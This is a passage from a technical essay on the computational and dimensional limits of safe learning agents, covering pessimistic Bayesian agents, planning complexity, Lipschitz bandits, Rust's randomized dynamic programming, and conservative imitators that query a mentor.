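The top set can be very large even when updating is trivial. Suppose the 60 facts are independent and the robot is 99% sure of each. The top set then contains about 24,000 combinations for β = 0.99 and about 43 million for β = 0.99999. If the robot knows nothing about any of the facts, all 2^60 combinations have equal weight, and the top set for β = 0.99 must include 99% of them.

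### Planning in one world-model

If the robot always knows its state and how each action changes it, planning is easy. With 1,000 states and four actions, working backwards through 44 steps takes about 176 million multiplications, which a computer can do in less than a second. In 1987, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that this problem is among the hardest in P. Dividing the work among many processors therefore probably cannot speed it up very much, but one processor can solve it in polynomial time.

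The same paper shows that planning is *PSPACE-complete* if the robot observes its state only partially. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, and PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in PSPACE. Planning is hard here because a plan may need a different action for every sequence of observations. With ten possible observations per step, there are 10^12 sequences after 12 steps.

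This result applies to a Bayesian learner even with perfect sensors, since it cannot see which world-model is true. Leike and Hutter cite a proof that the problem remains PSPACE-complete even if no action can change the hidden part of the state, as when a robot is unsure about the fixed layout of a building.

They also cite work by Madani and co-workers showing that planning with partial observation is in general *undecidable* when plans can be of any length, so no algorithm can answer every case correctly. This result doesn't apply to a robot that discounts future rewards and accepts a small error, because it can ignore everything beyond some horizon.

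Even with full observation, "polynomial" can be misleading, because the running time is polynomial in the number of states. Sixty yes-or-no facts that can change give 2^60 states, although a few pages of rules may describe them all. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* (Mundhenk, Goldsmith, Lusena and Allender, 2000) considers such compact descriptions. For some of them, provably no method can compute the optimal policy in time polynomial in the length of the description, whether or not P = NP.

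### Planning against several world-models at once

The worst case over many world-models can be hard to plan for even when each world-model is very simple. Suppose a robot passes 60 switches and sets each one to on or off. The settings don't affect anything it sees on the way. It has 250 hypotheses about what earns a reward at the end. Under each hypothesis, the robot earns the reward if it makes at least one of three particular settings. Under one hypothesis, for example, it must turn switch 4 on, switch 17 off or switch 52 on.

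If the robot knew which hypothesis was true, it could set one switch correctly and ignore the rest. A pessimistic robot needs settings that satisfy all 250 hypotheses, since otherwise its worst-case value is 0. Finding such settings is a SAT problem, so an efficient method for choosing the best worst case would prove that P = NP. Choosing settings at random does not remove this difficulty, because the robot can be certain of the reward under every hypothesis only if every combination it might choose satisfies all 250.

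The usual remedy is to let the worst case differ from state to state. Cohen and Hutter mention work from 2005, by Iyengar and by Nilim and El Ghaoui, on planning when the transition probabilities of a Markov decision process may be wrong. If the possible errors in one state do not depend on the errors in any other, a condition called *rectangularity*, the planner can work backwards and take the worst case separately in each state. For many simple kinds of error, this takes polynomial time.

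Rectangularity rules out much of what a world-model is supposed to represent, because it treats linked uncertainties as independent. Suppose a building has stairwells behind either its grey doors or its green ones, and the robot does not know which. A rectangular planner has to plan for stairwells behind both colours at once, even though only one colour has them.

### Counting the work of the pessimistic agent

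In an appendix, Cohen and Hutter give two algorithms that implement their definition. The first builds the top set by updating the world-models one at a time, in order of prior weight, until the leading ones are certain to hold more than a fraction β of the total weight.

To be certain, the algorithm must assume that some unchecked model may have predicted the whole history perfectly, so it can stop only when the total prior weight of the unchecked models is small compared with the weights it has already computed. Randomness in the world makes this slow. If every step includes a fair coin toss, even the true model gives a history of 100 steps a probability of only about 10^(−30). Suppose the prior gives all programs of length l a total weight of 2^(−l), shared equally among them. The algorithm then has to check every program up to about 100 bits long, which is more than 10^30 programs, and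 each further coin toss doubles the number.

The second algorithm chooses the action:

1. It sets the number of steps to look ahead, k, so that everything later is worth at most ε. With a discount factor γ, k is log ε / log γ, rounded up.
2. It lists every possible history of the next k steps and adds up the discounted reward in each.
3. It works backwards from the end. At each point it computes the expected value of each action under every model in the top set, keeps the lowest, and chooses the action for which this lowest value is highest.
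4. It goes through all the histories again to decide whether to ask the mentor.

With four actions, ten observations and two possible rewards, each step can turn out in 80 ways, so there are 80^k histories.

| Discount factor | Precision ε | Steps ahead | Histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 22 | 7 × 10^41 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 44 | 5 × 10^83 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 230 | 5 × 10^437 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 459 | 3 × 10^873 |

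If the robot makes one decision per second, even the last row covers less than eight minutes. A computer that handled 10^18 histories per second would need about 10^58 years for the second row, with only one world-model in the top set. In a day, it could look 12 steps ahead. A computer a million times faster could look 15 steps ahead in a day. With a discount factor of 0.9, this would reduce the largest possible error from 0.28 to 0.21.

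These numbers describe one deliberately simple algorithm. A better planner can merge histories that lead to the same situation, which is why the robot with 1,000 known states needed less than a second. But if the world-models depend on the whole history, a planner may never be able to merge two histories.

### A minimum at every step

The second algorithm differs slightly from the agent's definition. The definition evaluates a whole policy in the single world-model where its value is lowest. The algorithm instead takes a new minimum at every step, so the worst-case world-model can change from one step to the next.

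Suppose a robot can take a route with two doors or a longer route worth 0.6. Under one of its two hypotheses, only the first door sticks, and under the other, only the second does. The route with doors is worth 0.7 if one door sticks and 0.4 if both do. Its worst case over the two hypotheses is therefore 0.7, so the robot should take it. But the algorithm uses the worst outcome at each door separately, which amounts to assuming that both doors stick, though neither hypothesis allows this. It calculates a value of 0.4 and sends the robot along the longer route.

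The algorithm's value is never higher than the one in the definition, because a worst case that is allowed to switch can also stay the same. The robot is therefore at least as cautious. With the same posterior, it also asks the mentor at least as often, since it asks when the mentor might do much better than the pessimistic value.

The safety argument still works. It relies on μ_E, the copy of the true world in which rewards stop once the event E happens. If μ_E is in the top set, the algorithm can use it at every step after an action that causes E, so that action still has a value of 0. The result about matching the mentor's performance is less certain, because its proof compares the values of whole policies and does not directly cover a planner that switches between models.

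In exchange, the algorithm can work backwards, because the best choice after one history no longer depends on choices after other histories. Under the original definition, a single world-model has to be the worst for the whole policy, so the choices after different histories have to be made together. With the same 80 outcomes per step, a three-step plan involves 512,000 histories but about 10^253 policies. A method could avoid comparing these policies one by one, but the 60-switch example shows that no method is efficient in every case unless P = NP.

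### What the hardness results assume

The NP-hardness results rule out efficient methods only if P ≠ NP, and the results on random sampling and on planning with partial observation depend on similar unproved assumptions. The results on Solomonoff's prior, AIXI, undecidability and compact descriptions don't depend on any such assumption.

As of early December 2026, no one had publicly settled whether P equals NP, despite a run of related results found by AI. In late November, Anthropic and OpenAI published proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, on the same day. The Oxford researcher Varun Kanade notes in a Chinese news report, *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), that the original question still needs new methods. Experts disagree about how long that will take. *AI's assault on the impossible* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who feels that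 a proof of P ≠ NP is not far off. Lance Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that he does not expect to see one in his lifetime.

A stronger assumption, the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH), has already turned out to be false. It holds that every method for solving SAT problems with three options per condition, like the caretaker's notes, takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Kwisthout and colleagues had used it to prove that efficient inference on arbitrary networks is possible only if their treewidth is small. In October 2026, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* refuted the hypothesis with a method whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential. An internal Claude model found the method, which also counts the solutions, as exact inference requires. OpenAI announced a similar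 result at about the same time.

So the proof that small treewidth is necessary has lost its premise, but nothing changes for the robot. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. The new running time is also not polynomial, so it doesn't contradict P ≠ NP. Kwisthout and colleagues had already noted that an algorithm of this kind wouldn't.

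A proof that P = NP might not help the robot either. The polynomial-time algorithm could still be too slow to use, and planning with partial observation might remain hard, since PSPACE may be larger than NP.

### Worst cases and ordinary buildings

If P ≠ NP, NP-hardness means that every efficient method fails on some problems, but those problems may not occur in office buildings. Fortnow points out in a post on the blog Computational Complexity that P ≠ NP could be true while SAT solvers and neural networks work well on the problems people care about. Real buildings have plenty of structure to exploit, because what lies behind one door usually depends on the rooms next to it, and hardly ever on 250 logical conditions about distant switches. The hardness results are therefore weak evidence that a Bayesian robot would perform badly on an ordinary day.

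Hard cases are more troubling for safety, because avoiding catastrophe over a whole run requires the method to work on unusual days too. How much this matters depends on how the method fails. An exact solver with a time limit either returns a correct answer or runs out of time, in which case the robot can ask its mentor. Hard cases then lead to extra queries but do not cause accidents. A sampler, however, always returns an answer. If a danger has a probability of 1 in 100,000, a sampler that draws 10,000 cases from the posterior has about a 90% chance of missing it, and its estimate of the risk is then 0.

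A learner can also be designed to avoid the hardest calculations. Kosoy's delegative learner plans for one hypothesis at a time, so it never searches for a policy that is good in the worst case over many. The computation it needs per decision is polynomial in the number of hypotheses and states. With ten unknown yes-or-no facts, there are at most 1,024 hypotheses and the calculation is easy, but with 60 facts a single update could again take decades.

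## Whether the exponential cost of dimension can be avoided

A learner can sometimes avoid a hard calculation, as Kosoy's does by planning for one hypothesis at a time. The exponential growth in the number of regions needed to cover a space as its dimension increases is harder to avoid, because it comes from the similarity assumption itself. That assumption limits how fast risk can change, but a danger could still be in any of many places.

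### A danger in one cell

Suppose each of n coordinates runs from 0 to 1, and the risk of driving on changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. A bump that reaches a risk of 5% at its centre then fits inside a cell 0.1 wide. There are 10^n such cells, which is a million for the delivery robot's six coordinates. If the robot has measured the risk in half of them and found 0 every time, the bump may still be in any of the others. Using earlier results to choose the next measurement does not help, because every measurement outside the bump gives 0. In general, the robot must check all (1/ε)^n cells of width ε. Smoothness makes a bump of a given height wider, so there are fewer cells to check with kernel methods, but the number still grows exponentially with n.

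A similar argument limits every learner that relies on a mentor. Suppose the mentor takes action 0 everywhere except in one hidden cell of width w, where only action 1 is fully safe. If the robot's states are spread evenly, it passes through that cell about T·w^n times in T steps. Under local generalization, each wrong action can add a risk proportional to w, so the total risk is proportional to T·w^(n+1). With w = T^(−1/(n+1)), the total does not shrink as T grows. The state space then contains T^(n/(n+1)) cells, and a robot that queries in only a small share of them will probably miss the hidden one.

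So no algorithm can guarantee a vanishing risk with far fewer than T^(n/(n+1)) queries, even though the mentor's policy is very simple. With one coordinate, the limit is √T, which the bucket algorithm for a corridor nearly reaches. With six coordinates and a million steps, the limit is about 139,000 queries, ignoring constants, compared with 373,000 in Plaut and colleagues' bound. A perfect algorithm might reach a query rate of 1% after 10^14 steps instead of 10^28. At a thousand decisions per second, 10^14 steps would still take more than 3,000 years.

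### Lower bounds for earning reward

The same difficulty appears when nothing is dangerous. In a *Lipschitz bandit* problem, the learner repeatedly picks a point in a space and receives a noisy reward whose average changes gradually from point to point. *Multi-Armed Bandits in Metric Spaces* (2008) describes the standard hard case as a needle in a haystack, where many separate regions have identical rewards and one has a slightly higher reward.

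If the better region's reward is ε higher, the learner needs about 1/ε² tries in a region to detect the difference despite the noise. With ε^(−b) regions, it needs about ε^(−(b+2)) tries in total, and until then it loses about ε on most tries. Over T tries, the total loss is therefore about T^((b+1)/(b+2)). This is the rate that Srinivas and colleagues cite for Lipschitz functions, with b in place of d. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives it as a lower bound for any algorithm in any space whose covering number, the number of balls of radius ε needed to cover it, grows at least as fast as ε^(−b).

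These hard cases are contrived, as *Bandits and Experts in Metric Spaces* (2013) acknowledges. The paper analyses a "zooming" algorithm that concentrates on promising regions. The algorithm's regret depends on how many balls are needed to cover only the nearly optimal points. For a smooth reward function in d dimensions, the effective dimension can be d/2. With d = 10, reducing average regret to 0.1 would then take about 10^7 steps instead of 10^12. If reward falls in proportion to the distance from a single best point, the effective dimension is 0.

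Zooming is less useful for avoiding catastrophe, because the algorithm identifies bad regions by trying them. For example, a robot would test a few points in every stairwell before concentrating on the corridors, and it would fall during those tests.

Bandit bounds do not carry over automatically to a moving robot, because it cannot jump to any state it likes. Ortner and Ryabko (2013) studied this case in *Online Regret Bounds for Undiscounted Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, assuming that every error is recoverable. Their algorithm divides each of d coordinates into m intervals and treats all states in a cell as one. Over T steps, the regret from learning about the cells grows as m^d·√T, and the regret from ignoring differences within them grows as T/m. Setting m = T^(1/(2d+2)) makes the two equal and gives T^((2d+1)/(2d+2)), the same exponent as in the mentor-based learner's bounds.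 For six coordinates and a million steps, m is 2.7, so the algorithm can divide each coordinate into only two or three intervals.

But this is an upper bound, and the agreement between the two exponents does not prove that either is the best possible. Ortner and Ryabko's lower bound is of order √T. *A Tractable Algorithm For Finite-Horizon Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Gampa, Kondamudi and Lakshmanan, 2019) raises it to T^(2/3) for finite-horizon problems and algorithms that divide the state space into cells, which is still below Ortner and Ryabko's upper bound of T^(3/4) for one coordinate. The exponent may therefore improve, but the hidden-cell argument shows that exponential growth with dimension cannot be avoided for Lipschitz problems in general.

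### Planning with a perfect simulator

Planning in high dimensions takes a lot of computation even when the planner can look up how the world works. *The Complexity of Dynamic Programming* (Chow and Tsitsiklis, 1989) considers a planner that can ask an oracle for the cost of any control in any state, and for the probability density of any next state. Both quantities change gradually across states and controls. The planner must compute the *value function*, here the lowest expected discounted cost from each state, to within ε.

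With n state coordinates, m control coordinates, discount factor α and permitted error ε, the planner needs at least on the order of 1/((1−α)ε)^(2n+m) look-ups. The n is doubled in the exponent because each transition has a starting state and a next state. For a robot with six state coordinates and one control, the exponent is 13, so halving the permitted error multiplies this lower bound by 8,192.

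The proof places small pyramids in the cells that the planner has not looked up. Adding pyramids over low-cost next states and subtracting equal ones over high-cost next states lowers the true cost without changing any answer the planner has received. The planner must therefore give the same output for two problems with different values.

That bound assumes the effects of the starting state soon wash out. Without this assumption, the lower bound contains (1−α)² in place of 1−α, which makes it 10^26 times larger for α = 0.99 and an exponent of 13. The proof uses two regions, and the planner has seen no transition out of either. One region costs 1 per step and the other costs nothing. Starting in the costly region, the total discounted cost is 100 if there is no way out, but about 50 if the unexamined cells contain a 1% chance per step of crossing to the free region. If the two costs are swapped,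 the unseen transition leads into Hell instead, at least for a planner that is only evaluating a fixed policy.

Matching upper bounds show that this many look-ups are enough. However, the theorem is about computing values, and a planner might conceivably choose good actions without knowing their values accurately. Chow and Tsitsiklis first gave a short argument that the bound also applies to such a planner. In *Errata “The Complexity of Dynamic Programming”* (2007), they withdrew the argument as insufficient, though they still thought the claim was most likely true.

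### Rust's random states

The economist John Rust proposed using random sampling to get around this bound. Random sampling estimates averages well because its error does not depend directly on the number of dimensions. To average a function over ten coordinates, a grid with ten divisions per coordinate needs ten billion points, while 100 random points give an error of about a tenth of the function's standard deviation.

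*Using Randomization to Break the Curse of Dimensionality* (Rust, 1996) applies this to problems with continuous states and a finite set of actions. The method draws a sample of states once. It estimates the future value of an action by averaging the values of the sampled states, with more weight on those the action is more likely to lead to, and repeats the averaging until the values settle. The same formula then gives the value of any other state, so the method does not need to interpolate between grid points.

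Rust proved that the computation for a randomized method grows at most as d⁴/((1−β)⁸ε⁴) for d state coordinates and discount factor β. Doubling d multiplies this bound by 16, but squares the bound for methods without randomness. Randomness does not remove the exponential growth in computation for approximating an arbitrary function or finding its maximum, and looking for a hidden danger is more like finding a maximum than taking an average.

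The result also depends on a very restrictive condition. Suppose each of the robot's coordinates can change by at most 5% of its range in either direction per step. The next state then lies in a region that spans a tenth of the range in each coordinate. With two coordinates, a sample of 10,000 random states includes about 100 in that region. With six, it includes 0.01 on average, so the sample almost always contains no state that the robot could reach next.

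Rust had already identified this needle-in-a-haystack problem. Bray (2022), in *A Comment on “Using Randomization to Break the Curse of Dimensionality”*, worked out how much it restricts the method. The method avoids exponential growth only if all but about log(d) of the d state variables behave like fresh random noise, nearly independent of earlier states and actions. In the robot example, the transition density has a peak of at least 10^d. If the peak can grow only polynomially in d, its logarithm grows only like log(d), and that logarithm limits the total amount that the past can determine about the next state.

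*Rust's Algorithm Under a General Sampling Density* (Bray, 2021) shows that choosing a better sampling distribution does not change the limit. A talk abstract, *Randomness Does Not Break the Curse of Dimensionality*, calls the remaining problems a "trivial class". That seems fair for robots, because their position, heading and load depend heavily on their previous values.

Bray also proved, under simpler conditions, that the method can give good values for all but an arbitrarily small share of states, and considers the difference between 100% and 99.9999% unimportant in practice. The difference may matter a great deal for a learner that must avoid traps, because a robot that visits a million states spread evenly over the space would land in the remaining 0.0001% about once on average.

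Even where Rust's method works, it saves only computation. It needs the transition probabilities as an input, and a learner in an unfamiliar building does not know them.

### States that fill fewer dimensions

The lower bounds hold for Lipschitz problems in general, so avoiding them requires a further assumption. One possible assumption is that the states a learner meets do not fill the space. Their *intrinsic dimension* k is the number of independent directions in which they vary. For example, if a robot always carries the same load at the same speed on the same kind of floor, and always faces along its route, its state has six coordinates but may vary in only two independent directions.

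Covering a k-dimensional surface takes about ε^(−k) balls of radius ε, however many coordinates describe it. If the designer knows k and sets ε to match, the argument used to bound the mentor-based learner's queries gives T^((2k+1)/(2k+2)) over T steps. For the robot, reducing the dimension from six to two lowers the bound for a million steps from about 373,000 queries to 100,000.

One way to measure k is to count neighbours. If doubling the radius around a typical data point multiplies the number of neighbours by 2^k, the data locally look k-dimensional. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021), Pope and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour method of this kind to estimate k at 7 to 13 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The table shows the query bound at the highest estimates.

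| Images | Numbers per image | Intrinsic dimension k | Query bound | Queries in 1,000,000 steps | Steps needed for a query rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 13 | T^(27/28) | 611,000 | 10^56 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 43 | T^(87/88) | 855,000 | 10^176 |

Using every number in an ImageNet picture as a coordinate would require about 10^602,000 steps. Low intrinsic dimension reduces that number enormously, but still leaves far too many steps. To reach a query rate of 1% within a billion steps, the intrinsic dimension k would have to be 1. An algorithm that matched the lower bound of T^(k/(k+1)) could reach that rate with k = 3. Low intrinsic dimension alone may therefore be enough for a robot on a few fixed routes, but not for one that recognises its surroundings from photographs.

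### Structure in the risk

The learner can also assume that the risk has a simple form, even if the states vary in every direction. Suppose the robot needs to estimate its safety margin to within 0.1 everywhere. Its state has six coordinates, each ranging from 0 to 1, and the margin changes by at most 1 per unit change in any one of them. The table shows how many exact measurements are enough under different assumptions, ignoring the danger of taking them.

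| Assumption about the margin | Measurements |
|---|---|
| Limited slope only | 729,000,000 |
| Built from five functions of two inputs each | 12,500 |
| Sum of six functions of one coordinate each | 181 |
| Linear in the coordinates | 7 |

If the robot knows only that the margin's slope is limited, it needs 30 grid points per coordinate, or 30^6 in total. If the margin is also *additive*, meaning a sum of functions that each depend on one coordinate, the robot can vary one coordinate at a time and add up the effects. It then needs 30 measurements per coordinate plus a single baseline measurement, so the number of measurements grows polynomially with n.

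Additivity fails when dangers reinforce each other. Suppose the robot brakes at 2 metres per second squared on a dry floor and 0.5 on a wet one. Driving at 1 metre per second, it stops within 0.25 metres on the dry floor and 1 metre on the wet one. At 2 metres per second on the dry floor, it needs 1 metre. Adding the separate effects of speed and water predicts a stopping distance of 1.75 metres at 2 metres per second on the wet floor, but the true distance is 4 metres.

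A *compositional* model allows such interactions, as long as each step combines only a few quantities. For example, speed and slipperiness determine the stopping distance, which combines with position to give the margin. The exponent depends on the largest number of inputs to any single step, here two. The figure in the table is for a robot that can measure each intermediate quantity and knows which inputs each step combines. If a designer leaves out an interaction, taking more of the measurements that the assumed model calls for will not reveal it.

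### Safe learning of a linear system

The strongest assumption in the table gives the strongest safety result. *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems* (Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2024) considers a system that moves from state x, which has n coordinates, to state A·x, where A is an unknown n × n matrix. The learner knows a safety region S and a set of matrices that includes A, and it can choose where each *trajectory*, or test run, begins.

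In one-step tests, a starting state x is safe if both x and A′x lie in S for every matrix A′ that is still possible. After each test, the learner discards every matrix that would have given a different result. If S and the initial set of matrices have flat sides, the learner can find a safe starting state efficiently by linear programming. The algorithm either learns A exactly from at most n trajectories or proves that A cannot be learned safely.

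Suppose a cart has one coordinate, its distance from the centre line of a corridor, and each step multiplies that distance by an unknown number a between −2 and 2. The walls are 1 metre from the centre line, so any start within half a metre of it is safe. If the cart starts at 0.5 metres and moves to 0.6, then a = 1.2, and the learner can predict the result of every other start. With six coordinates, a matrix with 36 unknown entries replaces a. Each test gives six equations, so six suitable tests are enough.

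This works because a small, safe movement reveals what a large, dangerous one would do, whereas a Lipschitz function gives no such information about distant states. The learner still needs some prior knowledge. If a could be any number, the only safe start would be the exact centre, where the cart does not move and the learner learns nothing.

One-step safety also assumes somebody stops the cart after the step. With a = 1.2, a cart left to roll from 0.5 metres hits the wall on the fourth step. For trajectories that never end, Ahmadi and colleagues assume that every possible matrix eventually brings the system to rest. A single trajectory is then usually enough for safe learning. They also extend parts of the method to noisy measurements and systems with a limited nonlinear term.

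A robot's motors may respond almost linearly to its commands, so this is a realistic way to learn how the robot moves. But the robot cannot learn where the stairs are this way, because the layout of a building is not a linear function of anything the robot can test nearby.

### Features that a network learns

Designers often do not know which structure applies, but a neural network may be able to find it. Suppose a risk depends on 50 coordinates only through one weighted sum of them, and is a cubic function of that sum. A designer who knew this form would have to determine 50 weights and four coefficients. A fixed kernel that treats all directions alike cannot favour the right sum, so in effect it has to fit a general cubic function of 50 variables, which has 23,426 coefficients.

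If only one direction in the input space matters, a network can adjust its features during training until they line up with it, and then needs only enough examples to cover a line. If k directions matter, the number of examples needed to cover them depends on k instead of the input dimension n, though finding the directions takes additional work. This helps explain how networks can learn from images even though the number of examples required for general Lipschitz functions seems impossibly large.

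But training can find a direction only if its effect appears in the data. When the risk is 0 everywhere except in one small cell, examples from outside the cell all have risk 0, so they don't help a network find any direction. The hidden-cell argument therefore applies to networks as much as to grids. The advantage of networks depends on the world having structure that appears in ordinary, safe experience.

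### Learning from old records

Plaut and colleagues suggest giving the learner an *offline data set*, a record of states and the mentor's actions in them, collected before the run. The learner would then find many more states familiar. The records could also train the default learner, which matters because training accounts for most of the query bound. Plaut and colleagues expect that this could improve their bounds significantly, but they have not proved a new one.

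Records replace the mentor's time with past experience, which may be much easier to obtain, but the space to cover is just as large. With ten coordinates, each divided into ten intervals, there are 10^10 cells. One robot that recorded ten states per second, each in a new cell, would need 32 years to visit them all, and a fleet of a thousand would need 12 days. With 20 coordinates, the same fleet would need more than 300 million years. Real records also cover the space unevenly, because robots repeatedly drive along the same corridors.

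The gaps in the data are likely to include the most dangerous states. A careful mentor keeps away from the edge of a staircase and so leaves few records there. Other dangers are missing because they are rare. If a spill occurs on one time step in 100,000, a data set of 100,000 independent time steps has a 37% chance of containing no spills, while a run of a million will include about ten.

Such gaps can also make the intrinsic dimension k look lower than it is. If every recorded floor was dry, slipperiness never varies in the data, so an estimate of k leaves it out. If a designer then keeps only the directions that vary, a wet floor looks identical to a dry one, and the robot drives on without asking. If the robot instead measures distance in all six coordinates, the wet floor is far from every stored state, and ten spills lead to at most ten queries. The robot can benefit from low-dimensional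 data and still ask about wet floors only if its measure of distance includes directions in which the data never varied.

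## How each route also meets the other's barrier

Both barriers can affect both kinds of learner, although computation is mainly a problem for learners that reason from a prior, and dimension for learners that rely on similarity. A prior-based learner may need as many mentor queries as a grid has cells, even on an infinitely fast computer. The similarity-based learner of Plaut and colleagues keeps a list of weights that can be too long for any computer to store.

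### What a small prior weight costs

By Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem, the chance that the pessimistic agent is the first to cause an event E is at most δ if

1 − β ≤ δ·c_E·w(μ).

Suppose each bit of description halves a world-model's prior weight. If the true model takes 100 bits to describe, w(μ) is 2^−100. If the clause that detects E takes another 20 bits, c_E is 2^−20. For δ = 0.01, 1 − β can then be at most about 7.5 × 10^−39.

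With such a strict β, the robot needs more evidence. At a grey door, its microphone stays silent with probability 0.9 if there is a corridor behind the door and 0.2 if there is a stairwell, so each independent silent reading divides the odds of a stairwell by 4.5. Starting from even odds, the robot can drop the stairwell from its top set after four silent readings if β = 0.99, but it needs 59 with the stricter β.

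Sensor readings are easy to collect, but they cannot rule out μ_E, the copy of the true world in which rewards stop once E happens. When the true model has gained nearly all the weight, μ_E has a weight of about c_E, and it stays in the top set as long as c_E is larger than 1 − β. With the stricter β, this applies to every event whose clause takes up to 126 bits, about the length of 16 typed characters. If "rides the lift" and "delivers on a Sunday" have clauses that short, the robot will not do either one until the mentor has done it. With β = 0.99, only clauses of up to six bits are certain to have this effect. Greater caution therefore takes more of the mentor's time, and a faster computer does not reduce that time.

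The initial mentor-led period that Cohen and Hutter propose helps with w(μ) but not with c_E. If it raises the weight of the truth to one half, 1 − β can be as large as 4.8 × 10^−9, and the number of bits in the example falls from 126 to 27.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, point out that the value of this remedy depends on how the hypotheses disagree. With a million equally weighted hypotheses, if each step refutes half of those that remain, only the true hypothesis is left after about 20 steps. But if each step refutes only one, the true hypothesis has merely doubled in weight after 500,000 steps.

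### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

Cohen and colleagues designed a learner that only imitates its mentor. It has no rewards and no world-models, so it never has to plan. It keeps a posterior over models of the mentor, and at each step it does the following:

1. It selects the credible mentor-models by the same rule that the Bayesian guardrail applies to theories, so a smaller α keeps more of them.
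2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of these credible models gives.
3. It takes each action with that lowest probability.
4. With the probability left over, it asks the mentor to act.

Suppose one credible model predicts that the mentor opens grey doors 70% of the time and goes around them otherwise, while another predicts 40%. The robot then opens the door with probability 0.4, goes around it with probability 0.3 and asks with probability 0.3. If both models gave the same probabilities, it would not ask.

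Let w be the prior weight of the mentor's true policy. The chance that this policy ever drops out of the credible set is at most α/w. While it stays in, the robot never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the mentor would. The paper also limits the queries. If θ_t is the probability of a query at step t and |A| is the number of actions, the expected sum of θ_t³ over an endless run is at most

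|A|·α^(−3)·(24/w + 12).

This forces the query rate towards zero but still allows unlimited queries. For example, θ_t = 1/√t satisfies such a bound and leads to about 2,000 queries in a million steps.

To keep the first risk at 1%, the designer must set α to w/100. The query bound then grows with the fourth power of 1/w, so each extra bit in the description of the mentor's policy multiplies the bound by 16. For two actions and a policy that takes 100 bits to describe, the bound is about 10^128. Cohen and colleagues call this dependence a weakness and do not know whether it can be improved.

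They also prove that events very unlikely under the mentor stay unlikely under the imitator, without resets. The bound is zero for events the mentor could never cause, but it is very weak for events that are merely rare. For example, with two actions, w = 1/2, α = 0.005 and a run of 1,000 steps, it guarantees nothing unless the event's probability under the mentor is below about 10^−42,800.

### Why one dissenter is enough

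Error bounds for ordinary Bayesian prediction usually grow with log(1/w), which is much smaller than 1/w. Suppose a learner considers a million equally probable mentor-models, each certain of what the mentor will do at every step, and follows the majority. Each time the majority is wrong, the learner discards at least half of the remaining models, so it can make at most 19 errors before only the true model is left.

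But if any error can be fatal, 19 errors are too many. The conservative imitator asks whenever a single credible model disagrees, and the answer may eliminate only that model. Suppose one of the million models is a standard policy, and each of the others differs from it at just one step, with no two differing at the same step. The imitator may then have to ask almost a million times.

In this example, a cleverer rule would not help much. Before any query, each model has a one in a million chance of being the truth, so every disputed step the robot takes without asking adds one in a million to its total risk. To keep the total below 1%, it must be prepared to ask at 99% of the disputed steps. In the worst case, the number of queries must therefore grow at least in proportion to 1/w, although the fourth power may come only from the method of proof.

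### Half a million models and 487 queries

Cohen and colleagues also ran their imitator on a small problem, where it did far better than the bound. In this problem, a travel agency employee recommends restaurants to three clients. Each recommendation consists of four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. For every client and feature, the employee says yes with a fixed probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. That makes 12 unknown probabilities and 3^12, or 531,441, possible mentor-models. A client who sees clear evidence of the wrong pattern quits for good.

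In the experiment, α was 10^−14 and the imitator ran 20 times, for 32,768 steps each. Clients want a recommendation on about three eighths of the steps. The imitator asked the employee for help about 487 times per run on average, or for about 4% of the recommendations, and no client quit. With a uniform prior, the theorem's bound on the sum of cubed query probabilities is about 2 × 10^50, which is too large to be informative for a run this short.

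A rough calculation explains the 487 queries. To discard a wrong value, the imitator needs odds of about 10^14 to 1 against it, or 46.5 bits of evidence. When the choice is between 1/3 and 2/3, each answer gives a third of a bit on average, so the imitator needs about 140 answers per client, or 420 for all three. The number of queries in this problem therefore grows with log(1/α), while the theorem allows it to grow as fast as (1/α)³.

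The problem is favourable, however. The same three clients keep coming back, and each answer gives evidence about four of the 12 probabilities. No wrong model can agree with the employee for 30,000 steps and then differ once. The posterior also splits into 12 lists of three values, so the computer updates only 36 numbers. The run shows that a large set of hypotheses does not by itself require many queries, but it doesn't test what happens when a danger appears only in one rare situation.

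### Dimension as description length

Dimension enters a prior in such situations. Suppose the robot's state has n coordinates, each divided into ten intervals, and the mentor makes one yes-or-no choice in each of the 10^n cells. A uniform prior over all such policies gives each a weight of 2^(−10^n), so specifying the true one takes 10^n bits. The last column of the table is for a simpler policy, which makes the same choice in every cell but one.

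| Coordinates | Cells | Bits to name an arbitrary policy | Bits to name the one special cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 6.6 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 20 |
| 10 | 10^10 | 10^10 | 33 |

Each answer from the mentor gives the robot one bit about one cell and, under this prior, no information about any other cell. With ten coordinates, the robot would therefore need ten billion answers. It uses Bayes' rule and never measures a distance, but it has the same problem as a robot that has to cover the grid.

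A prior based on program length can avoid this. If a 100-bit program computes the mentor's policy, specifying the policy takes 100 bits in any dimension. Such a program might compare the robot's stopping distance with the distance to the nearest edge, a rule that stays the same if somebody adds a coordinate for the time of day. If each answer rules out half of the remaining weight, about 100 answers are enough. With one or two coordinates, the uniform prior is at least as good, but with ten, specifying the policy by the short program takes a hundred-millionth as many bits.

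This saving depends on the mentor's policy having a short program, and hardly any policy does. There are fewer than 2^101 programs of up to 100 bits, but 2^(10^10) policies on the grid with ten coordinates.

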